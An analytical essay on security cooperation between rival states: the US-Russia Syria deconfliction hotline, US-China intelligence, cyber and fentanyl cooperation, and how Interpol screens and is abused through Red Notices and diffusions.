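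The meetings outlasted the useful exchange. By late 2008 the joint working group on counterterrorism had held 16 sessions, and its recent work included a seminar on airline security and a conference on public–private partnerships, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *The United States-Russia Working Group on Counterterrorism Joint Press Statement*. Such work may be useful, but it does not require either side to reveal secrets. By July 2015 the group had stopped meeting, and a Russian deputy foreign minister was asking to revive it, Interfax reported in *Russian Foreign Ministry calls for resumption of Russian-U.S. bilateral cooperation on counterterrorism* (2015).

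### A telephone line between two air forces

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015 to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power. An American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State there. In October the United States and Russia signed a memorandum on air safety, which set rules for aircrews, specified radio frequencies and created a telephone line on the ground. They kept the text secret at Russia's request, according to DW. Ferdinando reports in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* that the Pentagon's spokesman said the memorandum did not provide for sharing intelligence or target information, or for zones of cooperation.

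The hotline connected the American air operations centre in Qatar with Khmeimim, the Russian air base in Syria. A colonel at each end was responsible for telling the other where his country's aircraft were flying. On the American side, native Russian speakers handled the conversations. By August 2017 there were 10 to 12 calls a day, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. That October, an American general told The Washington Times (2017) that there were 15 to 20.

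The two sides disclosed more than the Pentagon's description suggests. The same general said the Russians would call to say they were about to strike a place and ask, "do you have any friendlies on the ground there?" The Russians revealed a target by asking this, and an honest answer would reveal where troops were. But this information was sensitive only briefly, because the strike would make the target obvious and the troops would move. Neither side had to explain how it had found the target or what else it knew about the area.

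### The plan for a joint centre

In 2016 the Obama administration tried to go further, proposing in a plan that leaked in July to coordinate with Russia against Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate (Tabler, *Closing Loopholes in the Proposed U.S.-Russian Agreement on Syria*, 2016). On 10 September the US secretary of state, John Kerry, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a ceasefire. If it held for seven days and aid got through, the two militaries would set up a Joint Implementation Centre, according to Tabler's *Judging Kerry's 'Secret' Syria Agreement with Russia* (2016).

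The centre would have been in Geneva, where American and Russian officers could gradually have begun sharing information on Nusra and Islamic State targets and coordinating strikes. Egypt Independent reported that it would not have had the classified computers and live drone video of a normal joint headquarters.

Even this limited version alarmed the Pentagon. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, argued against it on a conference call with the White House before Obama approved it, according to the Washington Free Beacon. General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American officer, then told senators that the military would not share intelligence with Russia at the centre (Washington Examiner's *Top general says US won't share intel with Russians*). It is hard to see how the two militaries could have chosen targets together without sharing some intelligence.

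The main military objection to sharing intelligence with Russia was that it could expose American sources and methods. Russian officers who saw how the Americans used intelligence to prepare a strike in Syria could use that knowledge against them elsewhere, such as in the Baltic states. The analysis *Is US-Russian Joint Operation Against Islamic State Possible?* attributes the Pentagon's resistance to this fear. Intelligence officials also worried about revealing the positions of US-backed rebels, because Russia had been attacking them.

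US law was another obstacle. Congress had barred military-to-military relations with Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and the ban hampered even the officials planning the centre, according to PBS.

### The strike near Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016, a week after the deal, coalition aircraft attacked a camp near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. The coalition thought the men there belonged to the Islamic State, but they were most probably fighting for Assad.

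The mistake began two days earlier, when analysts wrongly labelled a vehicle as belonging to the Islamic State. They followed it to the camp and assumed everyone there belonged to the group. One analyst objected in a chatroom that the camp could not be the Islamic State's because it had a tank, but this did not change the decision.

The coalition then used the hotline to announce an imminent strike for the first time, because it was sending many aircraft to an unfamiliar area. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, the American caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the city's airfield, when it was actually nine kilometres south of the city. Russia might have prevented the attack if it had received the right location.

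The strikes began at 13:55. The Russians called at 14:25, but their usual American contact was away from the phone. The official investigation found that they chose to wait for the contact instead of telling whoever was there (KPBS, *Pentagon Finds Human Errors Led To Strikes On Syrian Government-Aligned Troops*, 2016). An American military spokesman had earlier said that someone else took the first call and found it "cryptic" (Babb, *In Controversial Syria Strike, Critical Minutes Lost Sorting 'Cryptic' Phone Calls*, 2016). Either way, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes in the 27 minutes before the message got through, and it stopped four minutes after it understood the message.

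American investigators could confirm only 15 deaths, while Syria and Russia reported 62. Syria declared the ceasefire over within 48 hours, and the joint centre never opened. Assad insisted the attack was deliberate, saying, "You don't commit a mistake for more than one hour." The delay on the telephone accounted for much of that hour. The advance notice and the quick stop suggest an accident more than a deliberate attack, although a Russian officer who had received the wrong location had some reason to suspect a trick.

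The failure led the two militaries to talk more. Pellerin reports in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that the Pentagon changed how its staff used the hotline so that urgent information would reach whoever was available. By December, the two militaries often spoke in real time just before strikes, according to MPR News' *U.S., Russian militaries sharing more information on Syria* (2016).

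### Notice of an attack on Russia's ally

In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat airfield to retaliate for a chemical attack. It told the Russians beforehand in several conversations over the hotline and avoided parts of the base where it thought Russians were, according to Reuters' *US informed Russia ahead of cruise missile strikes on Syria base* (2017). Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said the United States had "sought no approval from Moscow," TIME reported.

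Russia could have passed the notice on to Syria, giving it time to move people and aircraft. The United States evidently accepted that risk to reduce the chance of killing Russians.

Moscow condemned the attack and announced it was suspending the memorandum. But an American official said the same day that a Russian was still answering the phone, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Russia condemns U.S. missile strike on Syria, suspends key air agreement* (2017). The suspension let Russia protest in public without giving up the calls that protected its pilots. In May the two countries' top generals agreed to restore the memorandum in full. The calls continued even after June, when an American jet shot down a Syrian one as the pilots of two Russian fighters watched from above.

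### From the air to the ground

Keeping ground forces apart was harder. In mid-2017 the Russian commander in Syria told the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, to evacuate a small American base at al-Tanf within 48 hours or face attack. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and the Russian commander backed down. Townsend then set up a separate cell for ground operations, with its own phone and email link to the Russians. Robert Hamilton, the American colonel who first ran the cell, tells the story in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022).

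The Russians soon used the new link to demand exclusive use of an area 30 kilometres deep and 130 kilometres wide east of the Euphrates, the river that separated the two sides' operations. When the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), America's Kurdish and Arab partners, advanced into the area, the Russians said they were about to strike Islamic State fighters there. The Americans replied that the SDF and its American advisers were in the way. The Russians struck anyway in most cases, usually just in front of the troops. One attack in September wounded ten SDF fighters.

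The two militaries then met in Jordan and agreed that Russian and Syrian government forces could keep a small foothold east of the river. On 7 February 2018, Syrian forces and mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group set out from there to attack an SDF headquarters near the village of Khasham, where there were American advisers. The Americans warned the Russian headquarters that they would defend the base. In defending it, they killed "dozens to hundreds" of the attackers, according to *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria* (Hamilton, 2018).

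The line could not prevent the fight at Khasham, because the attack was deliberate. Hamilton, who had left the cell by then, thinks Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew about it, and used mercenaries so that it could deny involvement. But the Russian military disowned the attackers and did not retaliate. It knew from the warning exactly what the Americans would do, which probably made it easier to stay out. The head of US Central Command told lawmakers afterwards that nothing had changed on the line (Code and Dagger's *US, Russia Still Talking on De-Conflicting Line After Deadly Mercenary Debacle*).

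### After the invasion of Ukraine

Little regular counterterrorism cooperation remained when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two foreign ministries had held a dialogue in 2018 and 2019, which a senior Russian diplomat quoted by TASS called "dynamic, useful and productive". The diplomat said the United States had suspended it on an invented pretext. In September 2022 Yuri Kokov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said the United States had now cut all bilateral contacts on terrorism, according to TASS's *US cut all contacts with Russia on counter-terrorism*. Cooperation against cybercriminals also stopped that year. In December 2025 another Russian official said it could resume if the United States wanted, Interfax (2025) reported.

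Kokov blamed the United States, as Russian officials usually do. The word "all" was too strong if the contacts he meant included warnings, because the CIA still told Moscow about the threat to Crocus City Hall in 2024. Officials can pass on a warning if they have a way to deliver it, but they share intelligence regularly only when they expect to get something back.

The United States and Russia needed deconfliction in Syria because their forces operated close together, so their dispute over Ukraine was not in itself a reason to end it. Assad's fall in December 2024 challenged the arrangement more directly because it ended the campaign that had brought Russian aircraft to Syria.

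### Why deconfliction lasted but did not grow

Deconfliction was easier to sustain than intelligence sharing because each call was useful on its own. The two sides needed to agree only that they wanted to avoid an accidental war, not on who was a terrorist. They could also check much of what they heard, since both had good radar coverage of most of Syria and would soon have discovered a lie about an aircraft's position. In terms of the repeated game, the chance of catching a cheat was high, and this did not depend on a long or friendly relationship.

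The difference between air and ground supports this explanation. Nobody had a full picture of which ground forces were where, and the Americans most often disbelieved Russian claims about the ground. Even there, the two sides generally kept to a second agreement from the talks in Jordan, although neither capital had approved it, because each had its own reasons for respecting the line on the map.

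These reasons did not apply to sharing intelligence. A pilot only needs to know where another aircraft will be to avoid a collision, but two militaries choosing a target together have to show each other why they think it is the right one. Beebe argues that joint targeting needs much more trust than warnings do. Daily contact did not build that trust. Townsend told reporters in August 2017 that the Russians had been "nothing but professional, cordial and disciplined", weeks after one of them had threatened to attack his troops. Hamilton's experience on the line strengthened his belief that Russia saw the Americans as competitors.

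The 2017 defence act prohibited the Pentagon from cooperating with Russia in Syria, so the line between the two militaries could not have grown much, even though, according to the Carnegie Endowment, President Trump's inner circle came into office wanting closer cooperation. It is hard to know whether cooperation would have grown without the ban. But the ban did not exist in 2001, when both presidents wanted to share intelligence and had a common enemy in the Taliban, and that exchange still dwindled within a few years.

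## The United States and China on terrorism, cybercrime and fentanyl

For about a decade during the Cold War, the United States and China had a closer intelligence partnership than the United States and Russia had after 2001. Later US-Chinese cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs has been much less steady, usually growing when relations were good and shrinking when they were bad, even if the terrorists, hackers or traffickers were as active as before.

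### Listening posts in Xinjiang

In the late 1970s the United States wanted to monitor Soviet missile tests, partly to check that Moscow was keeping to arms control agreements. It lost two listening stations in northern Iran in the 1979 revolution. The mountains of Xinjiang, in north-western China, were even closer to the Soviet test sites.

The United States had already shared some intelligence with China during President Nixon's visit in February 1972. His adviser Henry Kissinger briefed a Chinese general on Soviet forces, including the power of their nuclear warheads, according to NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022), which presents reporting by the journalist Jane Perlez. But China would not commit to joint stations until the United States formally recognised its government in January 1979. A few weeks later China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, secretly visited CIA headquarters at night, looked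 at satellite maps of the proposed sites and agreed to the plan.

American transport planes flew the equipment to Beijing, where about two dozen NSA technicians taught Chinese staff to use it. The Chinese ran two stations, at Qitai and Korla, according to ThePrint's *How CIA & Chinese PLA joined hands in secret Cold War op*. Americans visited only occasionally to check on maintenance, Time reported after the secret became public in June 1981. Both countries received the data, which covered the accuracy of new Soviet missiles and how many warheads they carried, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981).

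The arrangement in Xinjiang worked so well partly because each side supplied something the other badly wanted. The United States needed mountain sites, and China wanted the equipment. Peng (2020), in *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter*, argues that Deng worked with Washington against Moscow mainly to acquire advanced Western technology. Either government would have lost its own benefits at once if it had ended the arrangement. A common enemy doesn't fully explain the success, since Britain and the Soviet Union had one too and shared far less.

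Cheating was also hard to hide. The stations recorded raw signals on American equipment, so China had little room to distort them. If China had held back a tape, American analysts would probably have noticed, because their satellites could detect the launch. The recordings also revealed very little about Chinese or American forces.

The partners kept spying on each other. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator, worked for China for more than 30 years before his arrest in 1985. The FBI later asked the State Department to classify China as having a hostile intelligence service, but the department refused because the label did not suit the overall relationship, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Acquiesced in China Spying, Record Shows*. A former official recalled that each side quietly arrested the other's agents.

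The partnership survived the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in June 1989. Soviet missiles still mattered as much to both governments as before. Washington stopped military sales and cut back diplomatic contacts, but *Intelligence Ties Endure Despite U.S.-China Strain* (Lardner and Smith, 1989) reported that month that the intelligence relationship continued. According to ThePrint, army trucks still left Qitai every two weeks that summer with tapes for analysts in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

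Neither government has said when the stations closed, and in 2022 Perlez was still waiting for the CIA and the State Department to answer requests for records. The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the main reason for the stations, though the two countries may have kept monitoring Russian tests for a while.

### Whom China calls a terrorist

The attacks of September 2001 gave the two countries another common enemy, but they defined it differently. China offered Washington intelligence, and in 2002 it let the FBI open an office at the American embassy in Beijing. In return, China wanted help against separatists among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. Some Uyghurs want an independent state called East Turkistan.

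In August 2002 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, announced in Beijing that Washington had listed the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small militant group, as a terrorist organisation. The United Nations listed it in September. American officials said they had evidence of their own, including a plot against the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan. But they also wrongly blamed ETIM alone for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths, which a Chinese government report that January had attributed to all East Turkistan groups together. Part of the American case therefore relied on Chinese figures that Washington could not easily check.

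The timing looked like a bargain, because the day before Armitage's announcement China had published new controls on missile exports, which the United States had long wanted. Washington also hoped that China would not block its policy on Iraq at the UN Security Council. These interests gave the United States reasons to list ETIM that were unrelated to the danger the group posed, though they do not prove that the two governments made a trade.

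The two governments also disagreed about what to do with 22 Uyghurs whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay, its military prison in Cuba. The United States let Chinese officials question them there in 2002 but refused to send them to China, where they might have faced torture. It did not finish resettling them in other countries until 2013.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi still promised to share more information about foreign terrorist fighters. But within a few years, China had detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in the name of fighting terrorism. By then, an American report on a Uyghur suspect could have helped Chinese police punish the suspect's relatives.

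In November 2020 the United States took ETIM off its Terrorist Exclusion List, which bars a group's members from entering the country. The State Department said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that ETIM still existed. Yet in February 2018 American commanders had announced air strikes on ETIM's facilities in Afghanistan. China accused Washington of double standards.

China's position is also flawed, because it has called peaceful activists terrorists and pursued some of them through Interpol. But UN monitors continued to report Uyghur militants in Afghanistan and Syria, many under the name Turkistan Islamic Party. Between 2002 and 2020, relations between Washington and Beijing changed more than the evidence about the group did, and the American listing changed with those relations.

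### The 2015 agreement on hacking

President Obama called China's alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before he and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on hacking in September 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. China denied the hacking, but during Xi's visit to Washington it accepted several commitments, which appear in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015).

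In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of its companies. Each would promptly answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, help to investigate cybercrimes and, where appropriate, report the results. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, and could use a hotline to raise problems with particular requests. Emptywheel's blog post *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) compared the hotline to the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, though this one was mostly for following up on requests.

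The agreement did not forbid spying for a government's own purposes. Earlier in 2015, Washington had disclosed that hackers linked by American officials to China had stolen records on more than 20 million people from the federal personnel office. A theft like that would not have broken the agreement. The narrow wording probably made the agreement possible, since neither government had to give up most of its spying.

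Obama asked publicly whether actions would follow words and remained ready to impose sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that known breaches by groups it believed to be in China had dropped by about 90% in two years.

But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It followed American charges in May 2014 against five Chinese army officers for hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which probably discouraged officers from stealing secrets for private clients.

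The remaining hackers may also have become harder to catch. Many analysts thought that hacking was moving from army units to more skilful groups working for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Some of the measured fall was therefore probably due to investigators detecting a smaller share of intrusions. Suppose that hackers carry out 100 intrusions a month and investigators detect 60 of them. If hackers then carry out only 40 and investigators detect 15% of those, or 6, known intrusions fall by 90% while actual intrusions fall by 60%.

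The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced it with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017. During the trade war that began in 2018, American officials said China was breaking its promise. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working in association with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusation.

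American pressure and Xi's reforms seem to have started the decline, and the agreement may have extended it. To the extent that China kept its promise, it did so partly to avoid sanctions. Once the United States imposed large tariffs anyway, China had less to lose by breaking the promise.

### A tip about "Diana"

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, became the leading cause of American overdose deaths in the 2010s, and much of it came from China. Chinese law listed fentanyl's chemical variants one by one, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and legally sell the result. In December 2018, at a meeting where Xi and Trump also agreed to a truce in their trade war, China promised to control all fentanyl variants as a class. From 1 May 2019, its law covered any variant that fitted a general chemical description.

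A 2017 fentanyl case shows how a shared tip can succeed. In August of that year, American homeland security investigators told Chinese narcotics police about an online seller who used the name Diana. The police traced the seller to a group with a laboratory in Xingtai, a city in northern China. They arrested more than 20 people and seized 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl.

Chinese police then sent back information identifying more than 50 people in the United States who had tried to buy from the group, and those leads prompted over 25 American investigations. In November 2019 a Xingtai court sentenced nine people, including one to death with a two-year reprieve, a sentence that courts usually reduce to life in prison.

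The Americans risked little by sharing the tip because Diana was already advertising to strangers. Chinese police could check it without knowing how the Americans had found the seller, and the case led to arrests in both countries. The tip also concerned ordinary criminals whom neither government had a political reason to protect.

The class-wide control sharply reduced direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States, but traffickers adapted, and Mexican gangs began making the drug from Chinese ingredients. Many of these ingredients, called precursors, have lawful uses, and the Chinese government, not the police, decides which ones to control. It had not controlled all of them, so police could say, often truthfully, that a seller had broken no Chinese law.

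### Suspended over Taiwan

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese police's forensic science institute, citing abuses in Xinjiang. The restrictions also covered China's national narcotics laboratory. Beijing complained that Washington was punishing the same people it wanted help from.

Relations had worsened by 2022. According to American officials, in the winter of 2021–22 China gave Moscow American intelligence about the coming invasion of Ukraine. In early August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Within days China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, cross-border crime, criminal legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. It also cancelled several military talks.

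Fentanyl and similar drugs were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, while few people in China used them. The suspension therefore harmed China much less than it did the United States.

China had suspended cooperation because of a dispute over Taiwan. It resumed cooperation in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi in California. In return, the United States lifted its restrictions on the forensic institute, which were part of a separate dispute over Xinjiang.

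The suspension may not have stopped every tip. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration told Chinese police about a group of chemical traffickers in 2023, but does not give the month. In August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced a man to six years in prison and his son to five and a half.

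### Tariffs and chemicals

In early 2025 President Trump imposed a tariff on Chinese goods, citing the flow of fentanyl, and raised it to 20% in March. China's foreign minister complained that the United States had answered goodwill with tariffs, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea in October 2025. *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (Walczyk, 2025) reports that Washington halved the fentanyl tariff to 10%. China agreed to stop shipping certain precursors to North America and to suspend its retaliatory tariffs, according to *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (Thompson Hine, 2025).

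| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cuts the fentanyl tariff to 10% | Requires permits to export 13 chemicals to North America |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court strikes down the tariff | Holds a drug intelligence meeting with American officials |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Adds three chemicals |
| September 2026 | Trump hosts Xi in Washington | Adds two more, making 18 |

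China kept imposing controls on more chemicals after the court struck down the tariff, so the tariff alone cannot explain its behaviour. But the two governments were still bargaining over other trade restrictions, and each new set of controls came around the time of a meeting between the presidents.

The latest joint case began in early May 2026, when American officials gave China the names of two suspects. Chinese police connected them to an existing investigation and in mid-August arrested 21 people, including both suspects, according to Global Times' *China, US jointly crack cross-border synthetic cannabinoid precursor case* (2026). The United States had already arrested two Americans, who allegedly used Chinese chemicals to make drugs for prison inmates. Chinese police seized the chemicals even though they were not on China's control list.

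The two countries have also worked together against online fraud. In 2026 they joined the United Arab Emirates in an operation that caught 276 suspects. FBI director Kash Patel met China's police minister in Beijing that July.

Nearly all of these details come from Chinese state media, which had reason to advertise success before Xi's visit. The police announced the 21 arrests two weeks before the visit began. The two countries' counternarcotics intelligence mechanism has met infrequently. It was set up in 2002 and held its 11th meeting in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). It has therefore met less than once every two years, though officials also talk between meetings.

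At the September summit, the presidents endorsed a reciprocal tariff cut and praised the drug cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They also agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. They reached no consensus on any major geopolitical issue that divides them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit*. Sharing information about drug traffickers seems to require a truce between the two governments, but not agreement on these issues.

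### How issue linkage makes and breaks cooperation

All these cases involve issue linkage, in which cooperation on one issue depends on concessions or behaviour on another. Walsh notes that linkage can discourage cheating, because a state that cheats on one issue may lose cooperation on others.

Linking two issues can also produce a deal when neither government would make its own concession for nothing. Suppose a crackdown on fentanyl precursors would leave China worse off by 1 unit and the United States better off by 4, while a tariff cut would leave the United States worse off by 2 and China better off by 3. If they trade the crackdown for the tariff cut, each has a net gain of 2.

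If China then stops the crackdown, it gains 1 but loses the tariff cut, worth 3, so it has a reason to continue. Without the tariff cut, stopping would leave China better off by 1 and the United States worse off by 4. This was roughly the situation in August 2022. Washington was offering little in return for help with drugs, so China gave up little when it suspended that help to punish the United States over Taiwan.

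Unlike ending the drug cooperation, closing the listening posts would have deprived China of American technology and data on Soviet missiles. This may be why the posts stayed open after Tiananmen, while China stopped the drug cooperation over a visit to Taiwan.

Linking cooperation to more disputes also makes it more fragile. If each of five disputes has an independent 10% chance of stopping cooperation each year, cooperation has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting one year and about a 21% chance of lasting three. This matters for police work because the Xingtai case took more than two years from the tip to the sentences, and the Wuhan case took about three.

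### Leverage and grievance

Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, argues that China makes its drug cooperation depend on its wider relations with the United States. The 2022 suspension is strong evidence for this, since Pelosi's visit had nothing to do with drugs. The timing of the chemical controls is weaker evidence. China may have held them back for meetings with Trump, but regulators also need time to respond when traffickers switch to new chemicals.

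China's complaint also has some basis. Washington restricted a police laboratory while seeking Chinese help against fentanyl, then treated lifting the restrictions as part of a bargain. It also imposed the 2025 tariff after cooperation had resumed. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts still want Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

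The American tariff was aimed at fentanyl, so China could hope to have it removed by acting on the drug, whereas American police work could not have resolved China's objection to Pelosi's visit. The leverage argument is stronger on this point, although the restrictions on the laboratory show that Washington has also let an unrelated dispute damage drug cooperation.

China tightened its controls after American threats in 2018 and 2025, and probably would have moved more slowly without them. But a threat works only if China expects the United States to stop punishing it once it complies. In mid-November 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to carry out tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on tariff cuts, trade, investment* (2026). China had just extended its suspension of several trade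 measures against the United States by only two months. If American investigators had sent a tip that week, it would lead to a sentence in late 2029 at the pace of the Wuhan case.

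## Interpol and other bodies with rival members

Police in hostile countries can still ask each other for help through Interpol, even when their governments are unwilling to trade concessions on drugs or tariffs. Interpol has 196 member countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Ukraine.

Interpol mostly carries ordinary police information, such as a fugitive's name, photograph and charges. A state asking for help to find a bank robber reveals little about how its agencies work, so states worry less about exposing sources than they do when sharing secret intelligence. The bigger danger is that a government will get other countries' police to hunt its opponents.

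### How a request travels

Each member has a National Central Bureau, which handles its Interpol business and writes to the other bureaus over a secure network called I-24/7. Suppose Brazilian police are looking for a man charged with fraud and think he has fled to Europe. *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the three ways their bureau can ask for help.

When Brazil is looking for a fugitive abroad, its Interpol bureau can ask Interpol to publish a Red Notice, a request to police everywhere to find the man and provisionally arrest him while Brazil seeks his extradition. The bureau can also send a diffusion, a similar request that goes directly to the countries it chooses, or message another bureau, for example to ask Lisbon whether he has registered an address there.

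Interpol's headquarters in Lyon checks notices and diffusions but does not normally check direct messages. Its constitution forbids activities "of a political, military, religious or racial character" and requires it to act in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists applies these rules. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, they consider whether the wanted person is a refugee or a political activist, and whether the case arose from a dispute between two states. They may also ask another bureau why its country's courts refused an extradition.

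If the task force rejects a request on political or human rights grounds, members may no longer cooperate on it through Interpol, but they can still do so through other channels.

The task force does not judge whether the suspect is guilty, and *INTERPOL's Updated Repository of Practice*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Interpol does not assess whether the charges are valid. A government can therefore disguise a political case as one of tax evasion or fraud, and the task force has to work out from the surrounding facts whether the case is political.

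Each country then decides what to do with an approved Red Notice, which is not an international arrest warrant. American police, for example, do not arrest people on a Red Notice alone. This freedom makes it easier for rivals to belong to the same body, because membership doesn't oblige the United States to hand anyone over to Russia.

A filter can also help an untrustworthy state get its legitimate requests acted on. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests from a country are political. Foreign police who can't tell which ones may ignore all 100. If Interpol stops 15 of the 20 and passes on everything else, only 5 of the remaining 85 (about 6%) are political, so police have much better reason to act on the requests they receive.

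### How much the filters catch

People who think Interpol holds improper data on them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body that can order Interpol to delete it. The table shows the latest available figures for the requests and both sets of checks.

| | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Red Notices in circulation | About 86,000 | January 2026 |
| Notices of all kinds | 27,525 | 2025 |
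| Diffusions of all kinds | 30,015 | 2025 |
| New Red Notices | 15,548 | 2024 |
| Notices and diffusions that the task force refused or cancelled | 2,462 | 2024 |
| Admissible requests to the commission | 2,586 | 2024 |
| People who got their files deleted through the commission | At least 322 | 2024 |

The first and last figures come from *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, part of an investigation by the French news organisation Disclose and the BBC into thousands of leaked Interpol documents. The 2025 totals come from the EJIL: Talk! article.

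Refusals and cancellations rose by 54% in 2024, from 1,598 the year before, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. Most had nothing to do with politics. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* reports that 194 were for breaking the neutrality rule and 111 for breaking the human rights rule, together about one in eight. The other 2,157 were for reasons such as missing information. The increase could therefore reflect more abuse, stricter checking or worse paperwork.

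Requests to the commission have also grown, from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026). Some people who file requests only want to know whether Interpol has a file on them. Many other people never complain because they don't know about their file or can't afford a lawyer. More than 90% of Red Notices are not public, and some people first learn of theirs at an airport.

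### Requests aimed at dissidents

Russia had 4,817 Red Notices and 5,240 wanted-person diffusions in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. That year the commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia and found that close to half broke Interpol's rules.

The share of all Russian requests that are abusive could be far lower than half, because the 194 files were ones that somebody had challenged, and they equal only about 2% of the requests in circulation. But it is probably higher than the share that has been successfully challenged.

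Some of the Russian requests were plainly political. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests before they went out. Seven were against the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin a year earlier.

Interpol can withdraw a Red Notice, but it cannot make a member release a prisoner. China used a Red Notice against Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist who had been living in Turkey, and Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport in July 2021. Interpol withdrew the notice the following month, but Morocco held him until 2025, as Tatlow (2026) recounts in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*.

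Belarus got around the checks on wanted people by reporting a stolen car. In August 2024 police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, and seized the car, which was in Interpol's database of stolen vehicles. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus. In a more conventional case, the filmmaker Andrei Hnyot spent a year in detention on tax charges that Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) calls fabricated.

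Tajikistan has nearly 3,500 Red Notices in circulation, a high number for a country of its size. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) reports that the country has used terrorism charges to pursue political opponents, as well as Muslims with no links to armed groups. Democracies misuse the system less often, but Japan's Red Notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson lasted 13 years before Interpol deleted it in 2025, citing political elements in the case.

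### Why diffusions were easier to abuse

Other countries cannot see a Red Notice until the task force approves it. A diffusion asking for someone's arrest goes by email to the chosen countries at once, and the task force checks it afterwards. The speed helps when a fugitive is about to board a plane, but it also lets police arrest a dissident before anyone in Lyon has read the file.

In December 2021 Italian police detained Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director, in Naples over a Russian diffusion alleging fraud. He spent 35 days in jail and two more months under house arrest. Interpol eventually decided the case was political.

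Interpol created the task force in 2016 and extended its work to existing Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions in 2018. Countries still receive diffusions by email before the task force reviews them, but each email now carries a warning that Interpol has not authorised the diffusion. Diffusions cannot be searched in Interpol's databases until Interpol authorises them. If the task force rejects one, Interpol asks every country that received it to update its own records, but relies on each country to do so.

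After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol went further and required all Russian diffusions to pass through its headquarters in Lyon before they reached anyone else. Three months later, it extended the controls to Russian police officers' messages.

Problems with the messages continued. In February 2023 the Moscow bureau asked Germany and Armenia for information about Armen Aramyan without mentioning that he was a Russian journalist in exile. It also obtained details from Turkey about Gleb Karakulov, who had defected from Putin's security service. An internal memo from January 2025 described "flagrant violations", including Russian messages about requests that Interpol had already rejected.

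Interpol has since loosened its controls on Russia, but it is unclear by how much. One Disclose article reports that Interpol eased them, and another that it lifted them. Charlie Magri, a former Interpol official and now a lawyer specialising in such cases, told Tatlow that Interpol may have lifted them at least partially.

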